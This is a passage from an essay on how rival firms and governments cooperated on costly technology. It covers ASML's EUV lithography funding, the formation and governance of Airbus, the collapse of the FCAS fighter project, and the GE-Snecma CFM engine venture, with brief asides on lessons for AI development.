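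Although the $250 million was private, taxpayers had paid for much of the earlier research. The laboratories had developed EUV in the 1980s under the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme. The Pentagon's research agency estimated that it spent another $1 billion on advanced lithography between 1991 and 2005.

According to VerWey, Intel received in return access to more than 100 laboratory researchers and the rights to all the intellectual property the programme produced. The Department of Energy kept a royalty-free right to use the technology for defence. Schacht and McLoughlin (1998) explain in *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology* that the government always keeps a free licence for its own needs under such agreements. In exceptional cases, such as a threat to health or safety, the government can also make the private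 partner license an invention to others.

*EUV LLC* (Gwyn and Wurm, 2008) records that the programme ran for six years instead of three. The laboratories delivered a working prototype, but it was still far from usable in a factory.

### Nikon stays out and ASML gets in

EUV LLC planned to license its results to toolmakers, and by January 1998 it was negotiating with several, including Nikon of Japan. Nikon then had 50% of the world market for steppers, and Canon, also Japanese, had 29%. ASML had 10%, and the American makers together had less.

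Critics feared that Nikon would use technology from American public laboratories to drive American toolmakers out of business. Supporters of the agreement answered that the consortium was paying for the research and should be free to choose the best toolmaker. They thought export controls and the rules favouring manufacture in the United States were enough protection. The agreement already had a "net U.S. benefit" clause, which essentially required participants to use the results to support American manufacturing.

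The government nevertheless prevented EUV LLC from licensing Japanese toolmakers. Intel pushed instead for the Dutch company ASML, which joined in 1999 despite objections from some American officials. In return, VerWey reports, ASML promised to open an American factory about as large as its Dutch one and to buy 55% of the components for its future EUV machines from American suppliers. It also agreed to share what it learned in EUCLIDES, its European research programme. The German chipmaker Infineon later offered $10 million for access, and the Commerce Department objected to that too.

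Keeping Nikon out did not protect the American toolmakers, and in 2001 ASML bought the lithography business of Silicon Valley Group, which VerWey counts as the last American supplier of lithography tools. The former head of EUV LLC wrote that failing to foresee the ban on Japanese licences had "prevented the development of a robust competitive environment."

This is probably only part of the explanation, since the Japanese companies had a government-funded EUV programme of their own. Canon had invested heavily in X-rays and Nikon in electron beams, and both methods failed commercially. Meanwhile, engineers kept finding ways to print finer patterns with DUV, which made EUV less urgent. Intel tried to keep a second supplier competing, and in 2003 it bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds, partly to get Nikon to commit fully to EUV. But Canon had given up by 2009, and Nikon gave up in 2011 because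 of the cost.

### The 2012 co-investment programme

ASML was then the only company still developing EUV machines, which had become far more expensive than planned. Toolmakers had quoted $15 million to $20 million per machine in 2001. The first pre-production machine, which ASML shipped to Samsung in 2010, cost $120 million.

In July 2012, ASML offered its largest customers up to 25% of its shares if they also helped pay for its research (ASML, 2012). Intel joined first and said it hoped to speed up the new technologies by as much as two years (Intel, 2012). TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea followed in August. ASML then closed the programme because it had reached its target for research funding (ASML, 2012).

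| Customer | Stake in ASML | Payment for shares | Promised for research, 2013–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 15% | about €2.5 billion | €829 million |
| TSMC | 5% | €838 million | about €275 million |
| Samsung | 3% | €503 million | €276 million |
| Total | 23% | €3.85 billion | €1.38 billion |

ASML passed all the money its customers paid for shares on to its other shareholders, so only about a quarter of what the customers committed went into development. VerWey's figures of $4 billion from Intel and $1 billion each from TSMC and Samsung include both the share purchases and the development funding. A company in urgent need of capital would hardly have paid €3.85 billion to its shareholders, so VerWey's description of ASML as short of cash at the time seems doubtful. ASML seems to have wanted its customers to share the risk of the research and commit themselves to the results.

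Only €277 million of Intel's €829 million in research money was for EUV. Most of it, €553 million, was for machines that could handle larger, 450-millimetre wafers.

The customers got almost no control over ASML. Foundations held the shares on their behalf, with no voting rights except in exceptional circumstances. The agreement also restricted sales of the shares and, for six years, barred any customer from raising its stake above 19.9%. ASML said the arrangement was meant to protect its independence. The American antitrust waiting period ended without regulators asking ASML or Intel for more information.

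ASML's chief executive, Eric Meurice, said the results would be available to every chipmaker "with no restrictions." But VEB's *Jaarverslag 2012*, the annual report of a Dutch shareholders' association, says the three investors would be the first to receive the machines. Both statements can be true if every chipmaker could buy the machines but the investors received theirs first. Intel had also committed to advance orders.

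### How rivals could share a machine

Chipmakers could buy the same EUV machine and keep their recipes for using it secret, as they could with the tools SEMATECH helped develop. In terms of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, they raised the spillover to nearly 1 for this one input and kept it low for everything else, while still competing on sales.

Intel promised 60% of the research money, but its rivals Samsung and TSMC shipped the first products made with EUV, in 2019.

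A chipmaker that contributed nothing could buy the same machine, so each customer had a reason to let the others fund the work. The shares probably reduced this problem. If ASML earned an extra €100 million from selling machines to chipmakers that had not contributed, Intel's share of the gain would be €15 million. The shares also gave the investors some protection against high prices, since they would get back a little of whatever ASML overcharged them.

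Promising to buy was also less risky for Intel than it had been for the partners in US Memories, because Intel's competitors could not buy EUV machines from anyone else.

### One supplier and the governments around it

The chipmakers now depend on ASML, which sells every EUV machine and roughly 90% of all lithography equipment. An EUV machine reportedly cost $350 million in 2023. Chipmakers without one can use DUV machines for more steps instead. ASML estimates that a chip of the 7-nanometre generation takes nine lithography steps with EUV and 34 with DUV. The DUV route works, but it is slower and costs more, and the extra steps create more chances for defects.

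A single supplier also gives governments a single place to intervene. After American lobbying, the Dutch government did not renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China, and Chinese chipmakers still cannot buy one. ASML could therefore keep Meurice's promise of machines for every chipmaker only as long as governments allowed it.

Because DUV machines can partly replace EUV machines, American politicians want to restrict both. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in late 2026, covers the more advanced "immersion" type of DUV machine and support for machines already in China. It would give allied countries 150 days to align their export controls with American ones, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). In *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, Reiners (2026) expects the bill to effectively stop ASML from selling new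 machines to China or servicing old ones, under threat of American sanctions. The bill had looked unlikely to pass until a scandal over Nvidia chips smuggled to China strengthened its supporters. Even if it passes, the White House could decline to enforce its toughest provisions.

China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's sales. The company's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued that the law would speed up China's development of competing machines, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Zhang 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible, since Chinese chipmakers that cannot buy foreign machines have more reason to pay for domestic ones.

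The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Supporters of the US bill had attached it to the annual defence budget, which Congress hoped to approve by the end of the year. But in early December, Senator Ruben Gallego said the bill was too broad and might have to wait until 2027 (IO+, 2026, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*).

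### What the arrangement required

The chipmakers needed a supplier that did not compete with them. ASML makes no chips, so Intel could pay for its research without revealing manufacturing secrets to another chipmaker. By contrast, some of the cloud companies that AI developers depend on sell their own AI models. ASML also had to remain independent of its funders. If Intel could have directed the company, TSMC and Samsung would have had good reason to worry about how long they would wait for machines and whether their plans would stay secret.

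ASML also benefited from being Dutch. In the 1990s the American and Japanese chip industries both regarded the Netherlands as neutral, which made it easier for companies from either country to work with Dutch firms. That neutrality has been much less useful in the dispute over China, where the United States expects the Netherlands to take its side.

The technology had to be one that a supplier could develop separately and sell as a finished product. If chipmakers had needed to exchange their recipes to make EUV work, they would probably have run into the same secrecy that defeated SEMATECH's first plan. EUV also needed long-term funding. Governments paid for the early research, when the commercial prospects were poorest, and the first products went on sale 27 years after Grove's $200 million. Few companies could have kept paying for that long. Intel could partly because its personal computer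 business stayed very profitable when the rest of the industry slumped after 2001.

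## Airbus: national aircraft makers become one company

The chipmakers that paid for EUV research kept competing to sell chips, but the aircraft makers of France, Germany, Britain and Spain cooperated more closely. They stopped planning rival large airliners and sold one range of aircraft under the name Airbus. Each partner kept its own factories for thirty years, until they combined them in a single company in 2001. Calls for an "Airbus for AI" seldom mention that this process was slow and quarrelsome.

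### Why no European maker could compete alone

In the mid-1960s the United States accounted for 82% of the non-communist world's aerospace output, Britain for 7.4% and France for 3.7%, according to the historians Lynch and Johnman. European airlines wanted a short-haul aircraft with 200 to 300 seats, and European manufacturers had at least four designs for one. Sud Aviation of France had the Galion, and the British Aircraft Corporation had the 2-11. Hawker Siddeley, also British, planned a longer version of its Trident and was studying the HBN 100 with two other French firms. According to *Early days*, Airbus' own history, if the manufacturers had built all of these aircraft, none would have sold enough to pay for itself.

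The problem is fixed costs. Suppose an airliner costs $1 billion to develop and each one sells for $5 million more than it costs to build. The manufacturer must sell 200 to recover the development cost. If four manufacturers split a market of 400 aircraft equally, each sells 100 and loses $500 million. If they instead develop one aircraft together and sell all 400, they earn a combined $1 billion after development costs.

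Aircraft also become cheaper to build as workers gain experience. If the cost falls by 20% each time total production doubles, the 400th aircraft costs 36% less than the 100th. An established manufacturer can therefore charge a price at which a newcomer would lose money, and the newcomer can catch up only by selling many aircraft at a loss.

Boeing also had the advantage of having developed its first jet airliner, the 707, alongside a very similar military aircraft, which helped it recover its investment faster. Georges Ville, Airbus's finance director from 1974 to 1986, makes this point in IRSEM's *Les programmes Airbus* (2025). His history is unusually detailed about money, but he helped design the Airbus system and calls it his "child," so his praise of it warrants some skepticism.

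The A300, the first Airbus, sold slowly. Air France received its first A300 in May 1974, but at the end of 1977 Airbus had only 13 aircraft left to deliver, barely a year's production and 3% of the world's outstanding orders. Hawker Siddeley had invested £35 million in machine tools for the wings alone and had needed another £35 million for other work on them.

To win customers, Airbus leased four aircraft to the American airline Eastern and paid, by one executive's recollection, about $800,000 to strengthen parts of New York's LaGuardia airport for them. Ville thinks the airline slump of 1976 and 1977 helped Airbus, because it delayed Boeing's competing aircraft until the A300 had proved itself. A company without government backing might not have survived long enough to benefit.

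### Britain withdraws, but its wings stay

In September 1967 the French, British and German governments agreed to start developing the A300. France and Britain would each do 37.5% of the work and Germany 25%. Sud Aviation would lead the airframe design, and in exchange Britain's Rolls-Royce would supply the engines, according to Kingsley-Jones of Flight International.

This bargain soon broke down. Rolls-Royce concentrated on an engine for the American manufacturer Lockheed and almost stopped work on the one for the A300. Roger Béteille, the French engineer in charge of the design, secretly drew up a smaller A300 with up to 250 seats that could use any of three less powerful engines. Buying an engine already developed for another project greatly reduced the cost, but it also removed much of Britain's reason to take part. The British government was already worried about the cost of Concorde,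 the supersonic airliner it was building with France, and it withdrew in April 1969.

Lynch and Johnman quote a later verdict that Britain's decision to leave was one of the "stupidest industrial policy decisions" a British government ever made. That verdict relies on hindsight, since anyone looking at the A300's order book in 1977 could reasonably have concluded that the decision was right.

West Germany, which wanted to rebuild its civil aircraft industry, offered to pay up to half the costs if France did the same. The partners still needed Hawker Siddeley's wings, so the British company stayed on as a subcontractor. Airbus' *Trouble and strife* recounts that Hawker Siddeley could attend board meetings but not vote, and that the German government lent it money when the British government would not. A strict rule of fair return, under which each country's industry gets contracts in proportion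 to that country's funding, would have excluded Hawker Siddeley.

Béteille divided the work mostly by each partner's skills. The French built the cockpit, the control systems and the lower centre of the fuselage, and the Germans built most of the rest of the fuselage. The Dutch made the moving parts of the wings, and the Spanish later took on the horizontal tail. Felix Kracht, the German engineer who ran production, insisted that each task be done "once, and in a single place." This meant the partners avoided paying for duplicate production lines, and each could concentrate on getting better at making its own part.

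France's Aérospatiale and Deutsche Airbus, a group of German firms, set up Airbus Industrie in December 1970. Aérospatiale had already absorbed Sud Aviation. Key.Aero lists Airbus Industrie's ownership shares up to 1979, and Kingsley-Jones lists those for 2001.

| Year | France | Germany | Britain | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 50% | 50% | – | – |
| 1971 | 47.9% | 47.9% | – | 4.2% |
| 1979 | 37.9% | 37.9% | 20% | 4.2% |
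| 2001 | 80%, jointly with Germany and Spain through EADS | | 20% | |

Britain rejoined Airbus in 1979 through British Aerospace, the state-owned company that had taken over Hawker Siddeley. Boeing had offered British Aerospace work building parts for its new airliner but no role in the design, while Airbus offered both. British Aerospace took a 20% stake, which matched the wing work the British had been doing for a decade, so staying on as a subcontractor had preserved Britain's chance to return as a partner.

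### Partners as owners and suppliers

Airbus Industrie was a *groupement d'intérêt économique*, or economic interest grouping, a form of partnership under French law. It decided strategy, planned new models and dealt with airlines. The partners did the detailed design, bought most of the equipment and built the aircraft. Each partner was therefore both an owner of Airbus Industrie and one of its main suppliers.

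This arrangement made the venture easier to start. The partners didn't have to agree on what a German factory was worth compared with a French one, because no factory changed hands. Each government could see its money supporting jobs at home. If the project failed, each partner would still have its workforce and skills, which a full merger would not have guaranteed.

Airlines found the structure baffling at first, and Boeing dismissed Airbus as an irresponsible political consortium. But the structure gave customers one unusual protection. The partners were jointly liable for Airbus Industrie's obligations, so an airline could pursue them if Airbus Industrie could not pay a claim. Customers came to value this so much that they later refused to move their contracts to a more conventional company.

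The partners had put off deciding how to divide the revenue. When Air France paid 62 million francs for its first A300 in May 1974, Ville gave all of it to Aérospatiale, which had spent far more on equipment than Deutsche Airbus. Deutsche Airbus protested and stopped paying into Airbus Industrie. Aérospatiale then stopped too, and Ville refused to pass on any more revenue until the partners agreed on rules.

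Payments stayed frozen for more than two years. Ville considers the crisis useful, because nothing else would have kept senior people negotiating for so long. The partners settled the principles in 1976 and in 1978 signed an agreement to apply the detailed rules. They never signed the contracts themselves, which needed government approval. The governments did not reply, probably because approval might have committed them to paying more. According to IRSEM, Airbus operated under these unsigned contracts for decades.

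The rules separated each partner's income as a supplier from its share of the profits as an owner. Partners invoiced Airbus Industrie in dollars, the currency in which it sold aircraft. If the dollar fell, the partners therefore bore the loss, because they paid their workers in francs, marks or pounds. Airbus Industrie could set prices as if it were an American company, while each partner had to cut costs or ask its government for help.

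Separate accounts could not remove the conflict between a partner's roles as owner and supplier. If a partner with a 37.9% stake raised the price it charged the grouping by $1 million per aircraft, it would lose $379,000 in profit as an owner but gain $1 million as a supplier, leaving it $621,000 ahead. A partner with a 4.2% stake would gain $958,000 from the same increase in its own price. If all the partners raised their prices in proportion to their stakes, none would gain, but a partner that alone kept its price unchanged would lose money.

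Inflated prices could also lead to bad decisions. Suppose an aircraft costs the partners $40 million to build, they charge Airbus Industrie $45 million for the parts, and an airline offers $43 million. If Airbus Industrie knows only the prices, it expects a $2 million loss and may refuse a sale that would earn the partners $3 million. Ville recalls that in the negotiations the partners tended to seek the best division for themselves, while Airbus Industrie opposed any rule that would make the whole system less efficient.

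Nationality also mattered in appointments. When the head of Airbus Industrie was due to leave in January 1985, the partners could not agree on which Frenchman should succeed him, so they asked Béteille, who was about to retire, to fill in for three months. Germany asked for and got the second-highest post, and Britain got the post it wanted, finance director. The new German general manager found he had much less power than he had expected and left within a year.

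The partners remained rivals in smaller aircraft. In 1990 Aérospatiale and the Italian firm Alenia agreed to buy de Havilland of Canada from Boeing. British Aerospace, Aérospatiale's partner in Airbus, complained to the European Commission together with the Dutch manufacturer Fokker, and the Commission blocked the purchase. Deutsche Airbus's new parent company, DASA, then bought Fokker in 1993 and gave it up in 1996 after losing more than 3 billion marks. Ville thought the money would have been better spent on Airbus.

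### The single company of 2001

By the 1990s most of the people who had designed the grouping had left. New managers, particularly at British Aerospace and DASA, wanted a conventional company. Ville thinks they rejected the old system because it was unfamiliar. He argues that the old system motivated the people who ran the factories and let them react quickly.

But the critics were right that there was a problem, because the partners controlled the factories and Airbus Industrie could not close a plant or move work to a cheaper one without the affected partner's consent. It created a purchasing department only in the mid-1980s, to gain more influence over what the partners bought. A single owner could make decisions about plants and purchasing without renegotiating the partnership.

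Airbus succeeded commercially under its old structure. When the market slumped in the early 1990s, Boeing's production fell by more than half, while Airbus kept its own steady by taking a larger share of sales. By 1998 Airbus had reached its goal of sharing the market with Boeing. It had not yet become one company, so the merger cannot explain how it caught up.

Mergers among the partners made the last step easier. French, German and Spanish companies combined to form EADS, which took 80% of the new Airbus company in 2001. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, took the other 20%. The partners transferred 16 factories, including two in Britain, and their employees to the new company. BAE later set out to sell its stake to EADS and concentrate on defence. That would have been far harder if it had still owned the wing factories.

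### Did the public money pay off?

Governments advanced much of the development money, which the manufacturers were supposed to repay. Such advances appeal to manufacturers because the money arrives years before the first sale, when commercial lenders would be most reluctant to lend. The outcome for taxpayers depends on how much the manufacturers repay and when.

Using public figures, Ville estimated that the German government had spent a net 10 billion marks on its Airbus partner by the end of 1998. It had advanced 7.5 billion marks, received 3.5 billion in repayments and given 6 billion in other aid. State guarantees had kept Deutsche Airbus in business. When the carmaker Daimler-Benz took the company over in 1989, it agreed to invest 1 billion marks, and the state took responsibility for 7 billion in past aid and guarantees.

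On these figures, the German government had made a poor investment. Less than half of the advances had come back, and the estimate seems to count marks from different decades as equal. If a government lends 100 million marks at no interest for twenty years while paying 5% on its own debt, it needs 265 million back to break even. A company that expects its government to cover its losses has less reason to control its costs. The money might also have achieved more in another industry.

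Supporters of the spending can reply that repayments are the wrong measure. Later sales could still bring in more, and the state also collected taxes from a large new industry. Airlines benefited from having a second strong supplier. In the mid-1990s manufacturers delivered about 450 airliners a year, so if competition lowered the average price by $1 million, airlines saved $450 million a year. But many of those airlines were not German, and part of their saving came out of Boeing's profits.

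American manufacturers had public help too. Boeing had military orders, and in 1966 the US government agreed to fund its supersonic airliner, though Congress cut off the money in 1971. Even without subsidies of its own, Airbus would have faced a competitor with government support.

Whether the spending was worthwhile depends mostly on what would have happened without it, which the German accounts alone cannot show. Europe might have had no large airliner industry and Boeing little competition, in which case 10 billion marks may have been a reasonable price. But if another American manufacturer would have kept Boeing's prices down anyway, Germany paid mainly for jobs and prestige.

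### The Future Combat Air System

Decades later, Airbus was one of the rivals in a joint aircraft project that failed. France and Germany launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017, and Spain joined later. They planned a new fighter, drones to fly with it and a "combat cloud," a network linking the aircraft and their sensors. The latest estimates put the cost at €80 billion to €100 billion (Müller and Issel, 2026, *Why the Franco-German FCAS fighter jet project failed*).

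Dassault Aviation, which makes France's Rafale fighter, was to lead work on the new fighter, and Airbus on the drones. But each country was entitled to a third of the fighter work, and Airbus represented both Germany and Spain. Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, complained to French legislators that he was outnumbered two to one and had to negotiate constantly (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 58*, 2025). He called fair-return rules deadly to effective cooperation.

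Trappier wanted to copy Neuron, an experimental combat drone that six countries had built under Dassault's leadership. France had paid 51% of the cost. Every country got some of the work, but Dassault had assigned it largely by expertise. Saab of Sweden, for example, built the wings. According to *How to Manage the New Fighter Project* (Tran, 2025), Trappier denied press reports that Dassault was demanding 80% of the fighter work.

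Airbus said it accepted Dassault as leader but wanted the work divided in proportion to what each government was paying. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, also wanted to keep to the original agreement. Dassault had a case, because a leader that cannot choose its suppliers can hardly take responsibility for the result. But so did Germany, which would have been paying a third of the bill without any assurance that its engineers would learn to design a fighter.

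Sharing know-how was probably the harder issue. Dassault could already design a fighter without help and did not want to teach a competitor, according to ICDS's *The FCAS Collapse and Europe's Enduring Coordination Problem* (2026). German officials worried that without this knowledge they would depend on a foreign company to repair and maintain their aircraft. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described control of the system architecture, the overall design that makes the parts work together, as a key source of Dassault's competitive advantage. Dassault could give a partner the work on a wing, as it had on Neuron, without losing that advantage.

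RUSI's *FCAS* reports that political leaders had to step in to settle the work shares and access to the companies' existing intellectual property before the technology phase could go ahead. In 2025 Dassault and Airbus did not submit the bids needed for the next phase, which was to produce a flying prototype. By then the expected date for the finished fighter had slipped from 2040 to at least 2045, according to *France and Germany Set to End Future Combat Air System Program* (D'Urso, 2026).

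The governments also disagreed about the aircraft. France needed a fighter that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, and Germany saw little need for either. Early in 2026 Airbus's chief executive proposed building two versions, which made relations worse. After a last attempt at mediation, France and Germany abandoned the joint fighter on 8 June 2026, though work on the combat cloud was to continue. DW reported that the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, blamed the companies. But the governments seem partly to blame too, because they had never agreed on what kind of aircraft they wanted.

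Airbus's founders also had airline customers who wanted aircraft of different sizes and governments that cared about work shares. But in 1969 none of the partners had a successful large airliner to protect. Dassault had 239 Rafales on order in mid-2025 and could keep improving and selling them if the joint project failed. It therefore had more to lose than Airbus's founders by sharing its knowledge, and it could more easily leave the joint project.

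Trappier told the French Senate in July 2026 that Dassault had the skills to build an all-new fighter but not the money, according to Großwald's *Dassault's Trappier Floats a Super-Rafale Fallback and Confirms an Airbus Eurodrone Rupture* (2026). His fallback was an upgraded Rafale. Airbus, meanwhile, formed an alliance called Team Gen 6 with seven other companies, most of them German (Space War's *Firms to sign partnership for new fighter jet in Berlin Thursday*), but Pistorius ruled out a purely German fighter as too large for the country's industry. The high cost of working alone had brought the airliner makers together, but it was not enough to hold the joint fighter project together.

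In November 2026 Germany was still looking for partners. According to *Kampfjet-Nachfolge* (Linnemann, 2026), Pistorius planned to choose by the end of March 2027 between a new European project, possibly with Saab, and the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) of Britain, Italy and Japan. The Financial Times had reported that Italy's defence minister opposed giving Germany an equal role and would offer only observer status, with no part in the design. Italy denied this and said it saw observer status as a first step to full membership. GCAP aims to have its fighter in service in 2035, so its members have good reason to worry that a fourth partner would reopen the division of work and delay the aircraft. A new German-Swedish fighter would not be ready until the early 2040s.

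## CFM International: a joint jet engine with one partner's core kept closed

The joint European fighter failed partly because Dassault did not want to teach a competitor how to design a fighter. In the early 1970s, the American company General Electric (GE) and the French state-owned engine maker Snecma had a similar problem, which they solved by keeping the most advanced part of their engine closed to Snecma. In 1974 they founded CFM International, an equal joint venture that became the world's largest maker of airliner engines.

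### What each company lacked

Snecma had made military engines for decades and had worked on Concorde's engine, but it had little experience selling engines to airlines. In 1969 it began studying a civil engine of about ten tons' thrust for short- and medium-range airliners. Kennedy (2019), in *'Bowled Over With A Feather'*, a GE company history, recounts that Snecma had already held fruitless talks with Rolls-Royce and the American firm Pratt & Whitney. In April 1970 three Snecma executives met their GE counterparts in a Boston hotel bar and proposed building the engine together.

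GE had the technology Snecma wanted. The US Air Force had just chosen GE's F101 engine for the B-1 bomber, and the F101 had a very advanced core, the hot central section where the engine compresses air and burns fuel. But Pratt & Whitney dominated the airliner market, which GE had re-entered only in 1968. GE wanted a partner to share the cost and help it sell in Europe.

According to FlightGlobal, neither company could have produced the engine alone. That is probably too strong for GE, which was already studying a similar engine based on the F101 core. Money was the more certain obstacle. In his 1973 *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for International Economic Affairs* to President Nixon, Peter Flanigan put the development cost at about $350 million. He thought neither GE nor Pratt & Whitney would risk that much of its own money on an investment so slow to pay back.

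### Nixon refuses the licence, then grants it

American companies needed a government licence to share jet engine technology abroad, even if they owned it and meant it only for civil aircraft. GE's case was harder because taxpayers had paid for the core. Flanigan estimated that the government had spent about $100 million on the parts relevant to the new engine.

The fullest account of the dispute is Connor's *Approval of an International Jet Engine Cooperative Arrangement* (1976), a White House file declassified in 2012. In 1971 officials had let GE do a preliminary design study with Snecma on terms that excluded the B-1 core. GE read the terms differently and discussed the more advanced technology with the French. In 1972 it asked for permission to export the cores, along with tooling and instructions for assembling, dismantling and testing them.

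Aviation Week (1972) reported that by August the decision had reached the presidents of both countries. Nixon refused the licence on 19 September, according to the Nixon Library. Officials wanted to preserve America's lead in military engines, and the core would have reached France years before the B-1 entered service. They also expected know-how to flow only from GE to Snecma, because Snecma was much smaller and less experienced.

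The French president, Georges Pompidou, kept pressing the US government. In April 1973 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told colleagues that GE and Snecma were the one issue "Pompidou is bugging us on," according to the State Department's *Minutes of Senior Review Group Meeting*. As a compromise, GE had offered to delay exporting the core until late 1974, take charge of fitting the engine together, and do the most sensitive testing in the United States.

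Officials then argued about how much GE should pay. The State Department's *Analytical Summary of a Study Prepared by the Ad Hoc Interdepartmental Group* describes the demand that GE repay research costs as unprecedented. GE's existing contract entitled the government to $45–50 million over the engine's life. GE offered $20,000 per engine, which Flanigan expected to bring in about $80 million. The Defense Department wanted $100 million, half of it before any sales, but the law did not allow the government to give a low payment as its explicit reason for refusing a licence.

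Nixon and Pompidou met in Reykjavik on 31 May and 1 June 1973, and most accounts credit that meeting with saving the engine. The presidents probably discussed the engine on the second morning, which Kissinger had set aside for bilateral issues. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that their economic talk on the first day was about grain, gold and currencies. Pompidou's interest clearly mattered, but officials had prepared the compromise before the presidents met. Kennedy quotes a White House consultant who recalled that Nixon "couldn't have cared less" about the engine.

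Nixon's formal approval followed on 4 June. Under the final plan, GE would make the cores in the United States and deliver them to Snecma as a "black box," without detailed design or production technology. The licence had four conditions:

- France had to sign a security agreement protecting information about the core.
- France could not seek new European tariffs on American aircraft, or support other countries that did.
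- GE had to pay the government for using technology developed at public expense.
- France needed American consent, case by case, before passing information about the core to a third country.

GE received conditional approval in September 1973 and final approval once it had met the requirements. Pompidou had told the American secretary of state that he was disappointed about the core, but GE was "privately pleased" that the government had excluded Snecma from the core, according to Connor's file. The exclusion let GE keep its best technology to itself without telling its new partner that it wanted to.

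### How the partners divided the engine

The CFM56 is a turbofan, an engine that gets most of its thrust from a large fan at the front. Most of the fan's air flows around the core, and the rest flows through it. The companies divided the main parts as follows, listed here in the order air passes through them.

| Part | Company | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and low-pressure compressor | Snecma | Push air backwards and begin to compress the air entering the core |
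| High-pressure compressor | GE | Compresses that air much further |
| Combustor | GE | Burns fuel in the compressed air |
| High-pressure turbine | GE | Takes energy from the hot gas to drive the high-pressure compressor |
| Low-pressure turbine | Snecma | Takes more energy from the gas to drive the fan through a central shaft |

Snecma's parts therefore sit in front of the core and behind it. To design them, Snecma had to know how much air the core needed, at what pressure, and the temperature and speed of the gas leaving it. It also needed the dimensions of the joints and the shaft. It did not need to know which alloys GE used in its turbine blades or how GE had designed their shape. *CFM56 Turbofan Engines*, a 1976 engineering paper on the programme, treats defining and controlling these interfaces as a separate management task, alongside security.

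Both companies assembled complete engines, so GE had to protect the core inside a French factory. GE shipped each finished core to Snecma's plant, where the core went into a locked room that not even Snecma's president could enter. Snecma's staff delivered the front and rear sections to the room, and GE employees attached them to the core. Snecma then took the engine away to finish it.

This division is stricter than the one Airbus used for its wings and fuselages, where each partner mainly wanted to keep its share of the work. Snecma got half of a major civil engine programme but gave up the chance to learn how to build the core.

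### Sharing revenue instead of profit

CFM International manages the programme and sells the engines, which its parents build. Kennedy reports that the parents split the revenue equally and each keeps its own profit. For example, if an engine sells for $10 million, each parent receives $5 million. If GE's half costs $4 million to make and Snecma's costs $4.5 million, GE earns $1 million and Snecma earns $500,000. Neither needs to know the other's costs to calculate its share.

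To split the profit equally, GE and Snecma would have had to agree on what each half of the engine cost. Snecma could then have asked to see what GE paid for materials and how many hours it spent on each part, which would have revealed something about how GE made the core. Like Airbus's partners, each company would also have had a reason to exaggerate its costs. When partners split revenue instead, a company gains nothing by exaggerating its costs and keeps everything it saves by cutting them.

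The arrangement can discourage improvements that would benefit the partnership as a whole. Suppose GE could spend $1 million on an improvement that would raise revenue by $1.5 million. The partners together would gain $500,000, but GE would receive only half the extra revenue, $750,000, and so lose $250,000. It would therefore have reason not to make the improvement unless Snecma shared the cost.

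Discounts can also divide the partners. If an airline offers $8.5 million for the engine in the first example, each parent receives $4.25 million. GE still makes $250,000, but Snecma loses the same amount. Snecma would want to refuse the sale, but it could not prove that it would lose money without showing GE its accounts.

An equal split also works only if the two halves of the work stay roughly equal in value. The partners share final assembly too. FlightGlobal reports that the French plant assembles current engines for Airbus aircraft and the American plants assemble those for Boeing, which keeps the number of engines each partner assembles fairly even.

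### Five years without an order

The first CFM56 ran in June 1974, but for years no airline ordered it. President Carter cancelled the B-1 in 1977, and some GE managers doubted that the CFM56 could be profitable without a military programme using the same core. By early 1979 the partners had spent more than $500 million, according to GE Aerospace's *How legendary astronaut Neil Armstrong helped launch the CFM engine*. GE's chairman called the lack of a customer a "personal embarrassment."

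In April 1979, the partners were two weeks from freezing development of the CFM56 when United Airlines chose it to replace the engines on 30 of its DC-8s. The US Air Force selected it for its tanker aircraft in January 1980. Boeing then made it the only engine for a new version of the 737, and Airbus offered it on the A320.

Kennedy partly credits the partnership to a close friendship between the two companies' leaders, Gerhard Neumann of GE and René Ravaud of Snecma. The French government also helped by ordering the engine for its own tankers in 1978. The division of work probably gave both companies another reason to stay. If the partnership had ended, Snecma would have had no core for its half of the engine, and GE would have needed a new fan and low-pressure turbine.

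CFM delivered its 10,000th engine in 1999, according to CFM International's *CFM Marks 25th Anniversary, Delivers 10,000th Engine at 1999 Paris Air Show* (1999). By its fiftieth anniversary in 2024, it had delivered 42,500 engines to more than 650 operators, according to Aviation Week's *Check 6 Revisits*. It held 39% of the commercial engine market in 2020. Flanigan's royalty estimate had assumed sales of about 4,000 engines, but the partners had built eight times that many CFM56s by 2018.

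These figures show that keeping the core closed did not prevent a very successful product, though they cannot show how GE would have done with a different partner or alone. Flanigan had warned that the venture might take away part of American companies' traditional market and strengthen Snecma as a competitor. Snecma, now Safran Aircraft Engines, did become much stronger, but it sells its airliner engines mainly through the company it shares with GE.

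CFM's current engine, the LEAP, entered service in 2016 and was designed to use about 16% less fuel than the CFM56. GE still assembles the core for every version, long after the strict rules of the 1970s. In 2021 the parent companies extended their agreement to 2050 and announced RISE, a programme to develop technology for a successor whose large fan would have no casing. They hope to have an engine in service in the mid-2030s.

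### When a partner can use what it cannot make

Keeping a component closed protects its maker only if others cannot learn how to make it by examining the finished part. Engineers can measure a turbine blade, but they cannot tell from its shape exactly how the manufacturer cast it. A National Academies subpanel concluded that the critical technology in commercial jet engines lies in design, materials and manufacturing processes.

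American officials drew the same distinction in 1976, when Pratt & Whitney applied to develop a competing engine, the JT10D, with Rolls-Royce and two smaller European firms. According to Connor's file, NASA did not object to the partners exchanging finished designs and hardware, but it wanted Pratt & Whitney to withhold its design methods and manufacturing know-how. The Defense Department thought American companies were five to seven years ahead in processes such as making strong parts from powdered metal.

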